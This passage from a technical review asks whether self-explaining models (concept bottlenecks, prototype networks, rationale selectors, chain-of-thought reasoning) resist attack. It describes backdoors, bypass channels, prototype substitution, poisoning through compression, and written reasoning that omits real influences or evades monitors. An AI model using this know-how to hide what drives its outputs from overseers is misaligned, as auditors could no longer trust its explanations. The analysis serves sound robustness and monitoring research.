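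Lai and colleagues also report large improvements for 13 target species, but these figures are unreliable. For seven of the species, their success rate for CAT+ without a defence is much higher than the rate in the paper that introduced the attack, and matches that paper's rate for a different species. For species 48, for example, they report 95.1% without ConceptGuard and 22.1% with it, but the attack paper reports 4.5% for species 48 and 95.1% for species 52. If 4.5% is correct, the backdoor worked more often with the defence than without it.

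## When the model has a path around its explanation

The two-line proof holds only if the input affects the prediction solely through the explanation. Many recent models also have a path that bypasses the explanation, usually because their designers wanted more accuracy than the named concepts could give. An attacker can use this path to change the prediction without changing any part of the explanation.

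### What a second route does to the guarantee

Let r(x) be whatever reaches the head without going through the explanation E(x), so that f(x) = c(E(x), r(x)). If two inputs x and x* have the same explanation, then

f(x) = c(E(x), r(x)) and f(x*) = c(E(x), r(x*)).

The predictions for x and x* can differ whenever r(x) and r(x*) differ, even if the explanation E is the same. The remaining guarantee is only that a changed prediction requires a change in E, r, or both.

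In the earlier knee example, the patient scored 2.5, just above the 2.4 threshold for a referral. Suppose the designers add an unnamed number r to the score, and r is 0 for this x-ray. An attacker who changes the pixels so that r becomes −0.2 lowers the score to 2.3, and the model no longer refers the patient. The concept values stay exactly the same, so a hospital that logged the full explanation for each x-ray would find no difference between them.

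Designers could make the proof formally hold by counting r as part of the explanation, but that helps only if a person can read r. Users can read SENN's relevance scores because each one appears beside its concept, whereas an unlabelled list of numbers wouldn't explain anything to them.

### Concept models with an unnamed channel

A CBM can use only what its concepts record, and those concepts are often incomplete. Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, measured the harm by deleting concepts from two complete sets, one for birds and one for animals. They compared a CBM whose concepts are strictly yes or no with their own model, which adds 20 unlabeled variables.

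| Photographs | Named concepts | CBM, no bypass | With 20 unnamed variables | Ordinary network | Linear head given the true concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 112 | 69.6% | 71.8% | 68.6% | 100% |
| Birds | 22 | 47.9% | 68.2% | 64.8% | 84.9% |
| Animals | 85 | 92.3% | 92.8% | 92.9% | 100% |
| Animals | 9 | 68.2% | 91.8% | 92.5% | 76.2% |

The unnamed variables add little accuracy when the concepts are complete, but more than 23 points with nine animal concepts. The last column shows that at least 15.6 points of this gain must come through the bypass rather than from better concept prediction. A linear head given the true values of all nine concepts gets 76.2%, and Marcou and colleagues' model also has a linear head.

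In *Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, Debot and Marra (2025) showed that many designs fit the formula c(E(x), r(x)). The simplest give the head an unlabelled vector alongside the concepts. Hybrid post-hoc CBMs add an unnamed number to the concept score, as in the knee example. The bypass is harder to recognise in concept embedding models because it runs through the concepts' own slots. The encoder produces two vectors for each concept, and when the concept score is 0.9, the head receives a mix of 90% of one and 10% of the other. Both vectors depend on the image, so two images with identical scores can still give the head different information.

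To measure how much a model relies on its bypass, Debot and Marra run it twice on each input. The second time, they replace r(x) with values that don't depend on the input, such as its average over the training data. Their score is the share of inputs for which the prediction stays the same, so a score of 60% means that the bypass decided the class for 40% of inputs. (They give a margin of 2 percentage points for a score measured on 1,000 inputs, but the inequality they cite gives 4.3.)

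Models trained only for accuracy had low scores, even when the task was to add two handwritten digits and the concepts, the digits themselves, were sufficient. A linear head can only take a weighted sum of its concepts, so it can't detect that exactly one of two concepts is present, and the bypass supplies that combination. But models with a flexible head, which didn't need this help, used the bypass too. A bypass can therefore account for much of the prediction even when it doesn't improve accuracy.

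Developers can discourage this by penalising disagreement between the two runs. Debot and Marra trained a linear head to predict whether a celebrity looks young. Without the penalty, many of its largest weights belonged to unnamed variables. Adding it shifted the largest weights to concepts such as grey hair and lowered accuracy only from 84.94% to 84.75%. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes a simpler method, which switches off the whole bypass at random during training. In Debot and Marra's comparison, this method reduced reliance on the bypass less than their penalty did.

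A high score on ordinary inputs doesn't rule out an attack, since an attacker can look for the rare inputs on which the bypass decides the class. But the same two runs can also be used to check individual predictions. If the model gives the same class with the bypass fixed, the concepts alone produce that class, and the two-line proof applies again to all inputs that pass the check. In the knee example, the concepts alone give 2.5 and the model's own score is 2.3, so the hospital would know that something outside the explanation had changed the advice. The check is less useful when the concepts are very incomplete, because many predictions on inputs that nobody has attacked would fail it too.

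Correcting a CBM's concepts by hand is also less useful when the model has a bypass. When Marcou and colleagues used 500 unnamed variables and no special training, correcting the bird concepts left accuracy almost unchanged. The head received the corrected concepts, but the bypass still held the old information.

In their solution, the model learns how the unnamed variables vary with the concepts and adjusts them when a person corrects a concept. For one concept and one unnamed variable, the adjustment is the correction multiplied by their covariance and divided by the concept's variance. With a covariance of 0.5, a variance of 1 and a correction of 2, the unnamed variable moves by 1. Training also penalises wrong predictions made after someone has corrected every concept. The model then responded well to corrections whether it had 20 or 500 unnamed variables, and correcting all 22 bird concepts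 raised its accuracy above 90%.

This helps a doctor who edits concepts, but it doesn't restore the guarantee, because an attacker edits pixels and the encoder still computes the unnamed variables from them. Debot and Marra warn that a model can respond strongly to corrections while its bypass carries a lot of information about the class.

### Text models that classify only what they select

Some text classifiers avoid a bypass by discarding everything outside the explanation. A selector reads the whole text and marks each word or sentence as keep or drop. A classifier then receives only the kept parts, which are the explanation. Two texts with the same selection get the same class, but the selector's choice of what to keep can carry hidden information, a form of leakage.

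In *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?*, Chen, He and colleagues (2022) tested whether such a model can ignore text that an attacker inserts. If the selector drops that text, the classifier never receives it. The researchers inserted random words, random sentences from Wikipedia, and sentences written to resemble the relevant text without changing the right answer. For a positive beer review, a sentence of the last kind might be "The tea looks horrible."

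The random words and Wikipedia sentences lowered scores by only 1 to 2 points. The table shows how the third attack affected an ordinary model that reads the full text and two models, VIB and SPECTRA, that select which text to keep in different ways. The scores are averages over attacks at the start and end of the text.

| Task | Full text, before and after | VIB, before and after | SPECTRA, before and after |
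|---|---|---|---|
| Fact checking (FEVER) | 90.7, 77.9 | 87.8, 82.6 | 84.0, 76.5 |
| Yes-or-no questions (MultiRC) | 70.7, 63.0 | 65.4, 63.6 | 63.8, 63.3 |
| Finding an answer in a passage (SQuAD) | 87.2, 59.1 | 77.1, 56.5 | 65.5, 45.5 |
| Beer reviews | 93.8, 59.5 | 93.8, 88.0 | 95.4, 89.7 |
| Hotel reviews | 99.5, 79.3 | 94.0, 59.3 | 94.5, 51.3 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that selection generally makes models more robust, because the selecting models lost fewer points under attack on four of the five tasks, but those models often started with lower scores. On SQuAD, the full-text model still had the best score after the attack, and on MultiRC the three models finished within a point of each other. Selection gave a large advantage only on beer reviews, and VIB had a smaller one on fact checking.

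Another comparison, by Chen and colleagues, comes closer to isolating the effect of the path. They trained two models on passages that people had marked as relevant. One selected a passage and classified only that. The other read the full text and produced the passage as a separate output, so its explanation was off the path to the prediction. On fact checking, the first model lost 8.8 points under attack and the second lost 14.8. The losses were 5.0 and 7.5 on MultiRC, and nearly equal on SQuAD, at 30.0 and 29.7. Having the explanation on the path therefore helped in some cases, while having it off the path gave no consistent protection, since the second model lost about as much as the ordinary full-text model on all three tasks.

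Hotel reviews were the exception because the selector often picked the inserted words. The task was to judge cleanliness, and when the attack sentence was "My car is dirty" or "My car is clean", VIB selected the adjective 98.5% of the time. It selected "old" or "new" only half the time, and the version trained on beer reviews selected "horrible" or "fabulous" in a sentence about tea 20.5% of the time. The selector had learnt which words matter for cleanliness but not which object they describe. A reader can catch this error because the highlighted word is in a sentence about a car, whereas an attack through a bypass path may leave no such sign.

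The position of the inserted sentence also mattered. On SQuAD, VIB's score fell from 77.1 to 72.1 when the sentence came last, and to 40.9 when it came first. Training on passages marked by people made the selector better at finding relevant text but also more likely to pick the attack sentence. On MultiRC, the share of attack sentences that VIB selected rose from 35.8% to 58.7%.

A simple change to training worked better. Chen and colleagues inserted two random Wikipedia sentences into each training text and taught the selector to drop them. On fact checking, VIB then scored 87.6 before the attack and 87.0 after it. It kept the right sentence and dropped the attack in 65% of cases, up from 32%.

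These attacks were weak by security standards, because the attacker wrote them without looking at the model. Chen and colleagues expected that stronger attacks, computed from the model's gradients, would probably break every model they tested. *Adversarial Attack for Explanation Robustness of Rationalization Models* (2024) reports that inserted triggers changed the selected words while the prediction stayed the same. The models often picked meaningless words or the triggers themselves and dropped the words that people had marked. Adversarial training for the prediction didn't significantly help, although it had protected the heat maps in Hahnemann and colleagues' experiment. Removing the bypass secures the link between selection and prediction but leaves the selector, which is itself an encoder, unprotected.

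### Language models with a concept layer

Language models can also have a concept layer. Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues built such layers for text classification and text generation in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024), and their classifiers were competitive with ordinary ones. *Concept Bottleneck Language Models For protein design* (2024) describes a similar layer in a model that generates proteins. Completeness is much harder to achieve in text generation, because the concepts would have to cover everything a person might write about.

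Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, present Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters from Guide Labs. Its concept library has over 33,000 named concepts. At each position in a text, the model computes a long vector, the hidden state h, and from it a score for every token (a word or part of a word) that could go there. The concept layer splits this vector into three parts:

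h = known concepts + unknown concepts + remainder.

The known concepts have names and labels. The unknown ones, about three times as numerous, are patterns that the model learns without labels. The remainder is the part of h that neither group of concepts captures. The token scores are linear in h, so each score is exactly the sum of a contribution from each concept and one from the remainder.

The remainder is defined as whatever is left over, so the three parts always add up to the original h. The layer therefore passes every hidden state through unchanged unless someone edits a concept. It accounts for the score exactly but, unlike the bottleneck in Koh and colleagues' CBM, doesn't filter anything out.

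Madsen and colleagues, who developed the model, report that concepts make up 87.6% of the token scores, measured by the absolute size of each part. That figure includes both known and unknown concepts, so a reader who can interpret only the known ones has an explanation for less than 87.6% of the scores.

Even a small remainder can decide the output. Suppose the concepts contribute 7.0 to one token's score and 7.2 to another's, and the remainder adds 0.6 to the first and 0.2 to the second. The concepts supply more than 90% of both scores and alone would rank the second token higher, but the first has the higher total, 7.6 to 7.4.

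Guide Labs kept the remainder because a version without it performed too much worse. Later in training, the developers switched the remainder off 30% of the time instead of 10%, to make the model rely more on concepts. The exact split between concepts and remainder makes the bypass easier to monitor than in most concept models. An auditor can recompute the highest-scoring token without the remainder and flag every case where it changes.

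Editing the concepts was less reliable than you would expect from the arithmetic. In a late checkpoint, about a third of the concepts tested never became active, no matter how strongly Madsen and colleagues pushed the model towards them. They thought this was because training had not included such edits, so they added them in the next stage.

### Written reasoning

Many language models write out reasoning steps before they answer, a practice called chain of thought. The model reads these steps when it produces the answer, but it can also read the question, so r(x) is the entire input and the steps may not be a complete explanation, even though they look like one. *FACT-E* (2026) represents the process as a line from question to steps to answer, but an accurate diagram of what the model can use needs a second arrow directly from question to answer. Madsen and colleagues make the same objection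 when they argue that training doesn't tie the written text to the computation behind the answer.

Researchers therefore need to measure how much the answer depends on the steps. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (Xin, 2026) does this with a puzzle in which every correct step is known. Four letters sit in four boxes, and the model must track them through 2 to 24 swaps, writing the arrangement after each one. Xin replaced one written arrangement with a wrong one, let the model continue, and checked whether its answer followed from the false step.

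In the Qwen3 family, the smallest model (0.6 billion parameters) followed the false step 16–18% of the time, and the largest (14 billion) followed it 97–100% of the time. Part of the difference is skill, because a model that can't track the letters can't follow a false step either. But on problems where the model's own steps had been correct up to that point, the rate still rose from 39–44% for the smallest model to 97–100% for the largest. The original arrangement was still in the question, so a model could have detected the error and started again, but no model returned to the correct sequence more than 6% of the time.

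The larger models rely on the steps here because they can't do without them. When Xin asked for the answer alone, every capable model scored at chance, about 4%, on problems with four or more swaps. But with two swaps, success without steps rose from 9% in the smallest Qwen3 model to 58% in the largest (both after post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into an assistant), so a task that needs written steps today may not need them in a larger model. Xin's models are also small by current standards, and tracking letters is an unusually mechanical task.

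Results on ordinary tasks are more mixed. Xin cites a 2023 study by Lanham and colleagues in which larger models often depended less on their written steps. Xin also cites a later study suggesting that this kind of measure partly reflects accuracy. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a finding that altered steps lose their influence after the first 70 to 85% of the chain. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) points out that a test of the whole chain can't show how much the answer depends on each step. An answer might depend heavily on two early steps and hardly at all on the next ten, although a reader would take all twelve as reasons.

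Another test puts a hint in the question and checks whether the written steps mention it. If the hint changes the answer but the steps leave it out, the explanation omits a real influence. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* reports "faithfulness" of 39.7 to 89.9% across 12 open models, but according to Xin, the study behind these figures measured how often models acknowledged hints. A model can follow its steps closely and still omit a hint that shaped them, so neither measurement can replace the other.

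Xin found almost no difference between raw and post-trained Qwen3 models of 4 billion parameters or more in how much they relied on their steps. But *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* cites a result in which reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 points without reducing accuracy. Such a reward does not encourage the model to use the steps if it can answer from the question alone.

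Written reasoning is most informative when the model needs it to solve the task, and research on monitoring has found that models also have more difficulty evading a monitor in that case. Developers could try to prevent the model from bypassing its reasoning by computing the answer from the steps alone, without the question, much as a selecting classifier receives only the selected text. But the model could copy the question into its steps and again answer without relying on its reasoning, although a reader would be able to see the copied question.

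## Does the explanation mean what its reader thinks?

A model that computes its prediction only from its explanation still works with numbers, while its user sees the words or pictures that someone attached to them. Coupling guarantees that a score of 0.9 for "bone spur" entered the calculation, but not that the score measures bone spurs. If the score partly measures something else, an attacker may be able to change the prediction through that other feature, and a radiologist who checks the x-ray for bone spurs won't find the cause.

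### Small image changes that break a prototype match

When Chen and colleagues introduced ProtoPNet, they found that the image patches closest to each prototype generally showed the same thing, such as the heads of black-footed albatrosses. Hoffmann and colleagues tested whether the matches still made sense to a person when the image changed slightly.

In one example, a ProtoPNet matched a prototype of a bird's head to the head of the bird in a photograph. Hoffmann and colleagues then added faint noise, at most 8/255 per pixel, to the regions involved. The model now matched the head prototype to the bird's stomach, with a higher similarity than before, and still classified the photograph correctly. In the test on 200 photographs described earlier, this attack worked 99.5% of the time on one network and 93.0% on another. Adversarial training lowered these rates to 34% and 27%, but also lowered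 accuracy on ordinary photographs from 75.8% to 56.3% on the first network and from 79.6% to 58.8% on the second.

In another experiment, Hoffmann and colleagues used JPEG compression instead of specially computed noise. They heavily compressed the photographs of 100 of the 200 bird species and trained ProtoPNets on the mixture, as might happen when a dataset combines several sources. People can hardly see the difference, but when the test photographs were all uncompressed, similarities to the top prototypes fell sharply and overall accuracy fell from 80–82% to 45–50%. Photographs of the other 100 species were the same in both tests, so accuracy on the compressed species must have fallen by roughly 63 to 72 percentage points.

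The networks had evidently learnt to treat compression as a clue to the species, but the explanations showed only boxes around parts of birds. An attacker who supplies some of the training images could plant such a clue and later exploit it by saving a file differently. Compressing a random half of the training images nearly closed the accuracy gap and made the similarities steadier, but didn't fully solve the problem. Random compression also works only against clues the developer has thought of.

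### Car parts in a bird classifier

Baniecki and Biecek went further and replaced the prototypes. They trained ProtoViT on birds, then searched a set of car photographs for the patches whose encodings were most similar to each prototype. They stored those encodings in place of the prototypes and retrained the head. When one of the resulting models recognises a least auklet, a small seabird, its most important evidence is that the bird's eye resembles a car headlight, with a similarity of 3.23 out of 4.

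| Encoder | Original prototypes | Car parts | Parts of other bird species |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaiT-XXS-24 | 87.2% | 85.7% | 85.6% |
| DeiT-Small | 86.1% | 83.6% | 84.2% |
| DeiT-Tiny (smallest) | 84.5% | 77.8% | 79.7% |

The percentages are accuracies on bird photographs, averaged over five runs. The smallest model lost 6.7 points with car parts, but the CaiT model lost only 1.5 and did as well with cars as with unfamiliar birds.

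Projection, the training step that ties each prototype to a real image patch, makes this substitution possible because whoever runs it can use any images. ProtoViT requires each patch to come from an image of the prototype's own class, but this depends only on the image's label. In a simpler version of the attack, Baniecki and Biecek met the requirement by giving the car images random bird labels.

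The head receives only the similarities, not the patches. If a new prototype lies at distance e from the old one in the encoder's space, then by the triangle inequality its distance to any patch of a bird photograph differs from the old prototype's by at most e. (ProtoViT compares directions instead of distances, but the reasoning is much the same.) So if the encoder places a black car door close to a black wing, replacing the wing with the door hardly changes the similarities. When e is larger, retraining the head can probably compensate, because similarities to 2,000 fixed points carry a lot of information about a patch, whatever the points depict.

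The two-line proof still holds for the altered model, since its predictions follow from its similarities to car parts, but the reader's interpretation of the pictures is wrong. Projection guarantees that a displayed patch produced the stored prototype, but not that a person can tell from the patch which of its features the encoder responds to.

The car version of the attack is easy to spot if the user can see the whole source photographs. A version using parts of other bird species would be much harder to notice. The attacker also needs control of the model, and the attack makes the explanation useless without letting the attacker choose a false prediction.

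PIP-Net isn't open to this substitution, because it has no projection step and no stored prototypes to replace with car parts. But the developer still picks the example images that illustrate each prototype, and someone could swap these images without changing any prediction, because the model doesn't use them in its calculations. PIP-Net also remains vulnerable to backdoors.

### Whether people notice a wrong prediction

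Sceptics argue that people see resemblances because they expect them. *HIVE* (Kim et al., 2021), a set of studies with nearly 1,000 participants, tested how people use visual explanations. It compared ProtoPNet with ProtoTree, which arranges prototypes in a decision tree; BagNet, which classifies an image from small patches; and Grad-CAM, the post-hoc heat map. The explanations led participants to trust even incorrect predictions and didn't enable them to tell which predictions were correct.

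This supports the claim that explanations can give false security. It doesn't show that self-explaining models are worse than post-hoc methods in this respect, because Kim and colleagues drew their conclusion about visual explanations in general. They also studied mistaken predictions, not deliberate attacks.

*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises the design of these studies. Participants had to give fine-grained ratings of vague qualities, which people judge very differently. They saw the prototypes sorted by class, although many prototype networks don't work class by class. They also didn't see the similarity values, which all prototype networks use. Seeing the values might have helped them judge the predictions better, or it might have led them to trust a bad match because it had a high score.

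### Leakage in concept scores

Baniecki and Biecek recommend that developers of secure applications consider CBMs, because their concepts have labels. But a label only names a concept score, which can also carry information that the name doesn't suggest. Researchers call this leakage.

*Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) gives the example of a model with the concepts "fur" and "tail". Cats and dogs have both, so the concepts can't distinguish them. But the encoder might give cats 0.95 for fur and 0.90 for tail, and dogs 0.90 for fur and 0.95 for tail. A head that computes 20 × fur − 20 × tail then outputs +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, which classifies them perfectly.

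An attacker who moves each score by 0.05 can change the prediction from cat to dog, and the explanation still lists fur and a tail. In the earlier knee example, rounding hid the change, but here showing more digits wouldn't help much, because a person can check whether the animal has fur but can't tell from a photograph whether the score for fur should be 0.95 or 0.90.

*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* reports how much information a single concept score can carry. It compares knee x-ray models, each trained with only one of the ten clinical concepts, to an "oracle" that predicts the grade from the true value of that concept. The table gives the root mean square error in the grade.

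| Model | One concept (range over ten concepts) | All ten concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |
| Sequential training | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| Independent training | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
| Oracle with true concepts | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |

A jointly trained model with one concept did almost as well as one with ten, and far better than is possible from that concept's true value alone. Its single score was largely an arthritis grade, despite being labelled as the concept. Models trained sequentially or independently had errors close to those of an oracle that predicts from the true concept values.

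The same paper used saliency maps to see which pixels affected the bird concepts. "Wing pattern" depended on the whole bird and "leg colour" didn't depend on the leg, even with independent training. The researchers caution that saliency maps may not suit this purpose, but the result is plausible because the bird labels describe species, not individual photographs. Any feature that identifies the species also predicts its wing pattern, so training doesn't specifically favour using the wing. An attacker might therefore change the "wing pattern" prediction by altering the belly.

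### Why separate training doesn't remove leakage

Leakage can occur even when the encoder never sees the class labels. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed this with handwritten digits in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They trained an encoder on two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", but removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so the right answer to both was always no. They then trained a head to tell odd digits from even ones using only the two concept scores. Since the true concepts never vary in this data, the head should have scored 50%, but it scored 69%.

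The scores were informative because the encoder doesn't give every "no" the same value. A digit that looks a little like a 4 gets a higher score than one that looks nothing like one, so the scores reveal roughly what kind of digit it is. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even meaningless concepts, defined by random boundaries in the data, leak information in this way, and that using more of them increases the leakage.

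Giving the model a separate place for the missing information didn't help either. In one test, the class depended on three independent yes-or-no concepts, but the model had labels for only two. Mahinpei and colleagues added an unlabelled third score, hoping it would capture the missing concept. It didn't consistently capture that concept, and it sometimes carried information about the two labelled concepts. Concept whitening, which makes the concept representations uncorrelated, also failed, because uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other.

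Sequential training reduces leakage, but a score can still contain information beyond what its name describes. None of these experiments included an attacker, so they don't show how much easier leakage makes an attack.

### Rounding concepts to yes or no

A more direct remedy is to round each concept to yes or no before it reaches the head. Cats and dogs then both become "fur, tail", so the head gives them the same prediction. Rounding also makes a yes-or-no display match the full explanation. If a person sees the whole list and the head's weights are fixed, an attacker can't change the prediction without changing at least one listed concept.

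Havasi and colleagues compared soft CBMs, whose heads receive a probability for each concept, with hard CBMs, whose heads receive only a yes or no for each concept. In their bird results, a concept list counts as correct only if all 112 concepts are correct.

| Model | Whole concept list right | Species right |
|---|---|---|
| Soft, joint training (λ = 0.01) | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| Soft, joint training (λ = 1) | 47.7% | 75.4% |
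| Soft, independent training | 48.1% | 72.8% |
| Hard | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Hard, with linked concepts | 81.4% | 81.7% |

The first row is less alarming than it looks, because a model that gets each concept right 97% of the time, with independent errors, gets the whole list right only about 3% of the time. A more telling result is that when people corrected the models' concepts, hard models got better at naming the species but soft joint models got worse, because the corrections erased the leaked information.

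The model in the last row predicts the concepts one at a time, using its earlier predictions for each new one, so it can learn that an animal with fur doesn't have scales. Predicting them in sequence made each round of training about 60% slower on the bird data and seven times slower on hospital records.

The comparison overstates the benefit of hard concepts. In both the hard model and the independent soft model, the encoder learns from concept labels alone, so leakage can't explain why the hard model got 68.0% of lists right and the soft one 48.1%. Havasi and colleagues trained the hard model for 150 rounds and the soft ones for 60, and the hard bird models also had a more flexible head. On the hospital records, where both models had 20 rounds, they tied at 38.7%.

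These hard models don't fully provide the security benefit of rounding either. They draw 200 yes-or-no lists at random according to the concept probabilities and average the head's predictions, so changing "fur" from 0.95 to 0.90 still slightly changes the result, even if the display says "fur" both times. A model that rounds only once avoids this.

Even strict rounding leaves some leakage. Mahinpei and colleagues found that a modest number of random yes-or-no concepts can reveal more about an image than one would expect. Irrelevant concepts can also pass unintended information to the head, according to *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024), which proposes a model that reduces this leakage. A reader can't see the problem in the list, because each answer may be correct even when the answers together encode something else.

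### Measuring leakage

*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines leakage as what the soft scores reveal about the class beyond what the yes-or-no concepts reveal:

leakage = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c),

where H is the remaining uncertainty about the class y, c is the yes-or-no list and ĉ is the list of soft scores. For equal numbers of cats and dogs, "fur, tail" leaves one bit of uncertainty, like a coin toss. The soft scores leave none, so the leakage is one bit. Estimating these quantities is harder with many concepts and continuous scores.

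Other measures estimate how much one concept's score reveals about a different concept. The definition above can miss this extra information if it doesn't help to predict the class. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) describes one such earlier measure, called impurity. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) uses the idea of a minimal representation, which contains only the information about its own concept. A score that predicts "fur" accurately contains the right information, but it may also contain other information.

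### The case for keeping some leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that removing all leakage makes models impractical, because real concept sets are usually incomplete. With 22 of the 112 bird concepts, an independently trained CBM identified 47.6% of species correctly. A model with 500 extra unnamed values identified 73.3%, and its concept scores were about as accurate.

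To keep such a model responsive to corrected concepts, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a training penalty like the one Marcou and colleagues use. With the penalty, the model's head used the concepts much as the CBM's head did. On average, 4.3 of the five concepts with the largest weights for each species were the same in both models. Two CBMs trained from different random starting points shared 4.5, and the leaky model without the penalty shared only 2.0 with the CBM. Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if it supplies what the concepts lack and leaves each concept's information in a known place, where a person can edit it.

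This is a good argument for leakage in a model that people use to get accurate predictions and correct mistakes. It's weak when people rely on the explanation to detect tampering, because even benign leakage gives an attacker something to change that the reader can't interpret. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that safety concerns about leakage are legitimate and doesn't try to rebut them.

### Other attempts to match human meaning

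Some designers try to make prototypes correspond to things people recognise. According to Baniecki and Biecek, Pach and colleagues (2025) made prototype networks easier to interpret by aligning prototypes with parts of the object and separating colour from other visual features. This addresses a weakness seen in the car experiment, where the model matched blue birds to blue cars. But a prototype that matches beaks in ordinary photographs may still match a stomach after an attack, so this isn't yet evidence of security.

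ProtoPDebug, a method by Bontempelli and colleagues (2023), lets people correct prototypes that rely on the wrong feature. Baniecki and Biecek suggest that it could defend against manipulation, but they didn't test whether it does. Reviewers can correct only the prototypes they notice are wrong, so the method should work better against prototypes that show car headlights than against those that show patches from an unfamiliar bird.

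The layers of a B-cos network are built so that the whole calculation for one image reduces to a weighted sum of its pixels, which a person can view as a coloured picture. Because the network uses no prototypes or concept names, no stored example or label can misdescribe a score, but the person still has to work out what the highlighted pixels mean. Baniecki and Biecek point out that researchers have compared B-cos networks with post-hoc methods on a standard explanation benchmark but couldn't do so for PIP-Net or ProtoViT, because nobody had trained those on ImageNet, the large image collection such benchmarks use.

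## Does an explanation layer make the prediction harder to attack?

An attacker who can alter a model's explanation may still find it hard to change the predicted class. Rasheed, Abdelhamid and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Impact of Conceptual Bottlenecks on Adversarial Robustness*, argue that concept bottleneck models (CBMs) are harder to fool than ordinary networks because the concepts filter out details that an attacker would otherwise exploit. Others reply that named concepts give the attacker another target.

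Zhang and colleagues cite the concept attacks by Sinha and colleagues to support that reply. But those attacks kept the predicted class fixed, and the main experiments didn't include an ordinary classifier, so the results don't show whether the prediction is fragile too.

### Pixel attacks on digits and birds

Rasheed and colleagues compared a sequentially trained CBM, a jointly trained CBM and an ordinary network on handwritten digits and on the bird photographs with 112 concepts. All three had the same layers, including the narrow one that the CBMs use for concepts. They differed only in training, and the ordinary network never saw the concept labels. The experiment therefore tests the effect of the concept labels but not of the narrow layer.

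The attacker had full knowledge of each model and used projected gradient descent (PGD). Like the Ghorbani attack, PGD changes an image in small steps, but it aims to raise the classification error. No pixel could change by more than ε.

| Data | Condition | Most accurate model |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | ε above 0.1 | sequential CBM, by 2.15 points over the joint CBM and 3.67 over the ordinary network |
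| Birds | no attack | ordinary network |
| Birds | ε from 0.0005 to 0.001 | ordinary network |
| Birds | ε = 0.005 | sequential CBM, by 9.03 points over the joint CBM and 10.7 over the ordinary network |
| Digits | after adversarial training | ordinary network, slightly |
| Birds | after adversarial training | ordinary network, by about 9% |

On the bird images, the CBM had an advantage only when ε was above 0.001. If pixel values range from 0 to 1, its 10.7-point lead came when the attack could change each pixel by little more than 1/255, while Hahnemann and colleagues allowed changes of up to 8/255.

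Adversarial training removed the CBM's advantage, and a developer worried about attacks would probably use it. Rasheed and colleagues suggest that an ordinary network can adapt to the pixel changes it sees in training, whereas a CBM has to work through a fixed set of concepts.

They also tried two other attacks, Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool, on the adversarially trained models. On the birds, the ordinary network did best against both. On the digits, the joint CBM did best against Carlini–Wagner at every strength but one. Against DeepFool, the ordinary network did best at the lowest strengths and the sequential CBM did best above 0.1.

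For models without adversarial training, the only evidence of the CBM's advantage comes from PGD. As with the defence by Sinha and colleagues, the attack may have failed only because it lacked a useful gradient. A sequential CBM's concept scores can be very close to 0 or 1, which can make the gradient too small to use. Rasheed and colleagues don't report an attack that works without gradients.

The theoretical argument from Rasheed and colleagues also fails to show that a CBM is harder to attack. They measure vulnerability by the size of the gradient of the output with respect to the input. By the chain rule, a CBM's gradient is the product of its encoder's gradient and its head's. They expect this product to be smaller than an ordinary network's gradient because the encoder discards irrelevant detail, but they still need to prove that it is smaller. If the encoder can amplify a change threefold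 and the head can double it, the CBM may amplify it sixfold.

A second argument uses H(Y | X, C) − H(Y | X), where Y is the class, to measure the irrelevant information that the concepts C remove from the image X. But the model computes C from X, so C adds no information beyond X, and the difference is always zero.

Rasheed and colleagues also added concepts to the digits, such as closed loops and crossing lines. The ordinary network had the lowest accuracy on attacked images throughout. The joint CBM was about as weak at first, improved sharply with the fourth added concept and then fluctuated. More concepts can help, but the benefit seems to depend on which ones the designer adds.

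### Attacks through an image generator

Zhang and colleagues compared a ResNet-50 classifier with a CBM that computes its concepts from the same frozen ResNet-50. They used an image generator to change either a picture's latent vector (the numbers the generator turns into the picture) or the named concepts the generator computes partway through.

Those concepts belong to the generator, not to the CBM. If the attacker switches "black wing" off, the generator produces an image of a different bird, and both classifiers receive that image. The attacker in this experiment never directly changes the CBM's own concept scores.

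The tests used 15 concepts for the bird species and 18 for a set of ten everyday classes of objects and animals. Zhang and colleagues kept only images that both classifiers labelled the same way, so both started at 100%. They then attacked the generator and classifier together, using gradients to find the most damaging change. The table shows how many bird images kept their original label.

| What the attacker changed | Attack strength | Ordinary classifier | CBM |
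|---|---|---|---|
| Latent vector | 0.01 | 29.5% | 37.5% |
| Latent vector | 0.03 | 8.0% | 23.5% |
| Generator's concepts | 0.01 | 72.0% | 60.5% |
| Generator's concepts | 0.03 | 44.0% | 41.0% |

The CBM did better against latent attacks and worse against concept attacks. The attack strengths are so small that the concept attack seems to change the generator's concept values slightly rather than switch whole concepts on or off.

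The smallest gap, three points, may be due to chance. The percentages are all multiples of half a point, which fits a test of 200 images, and the gap would then be only six images. Zhang and colleagues call the experiment a stress test rather than a head-to-head comparison, yet their claim that CBMs trade one weakness for another relies heavily on it. The latent attack also depends on gradients, so the CBM's lead against it could have the same explanation as its lead against PGD.

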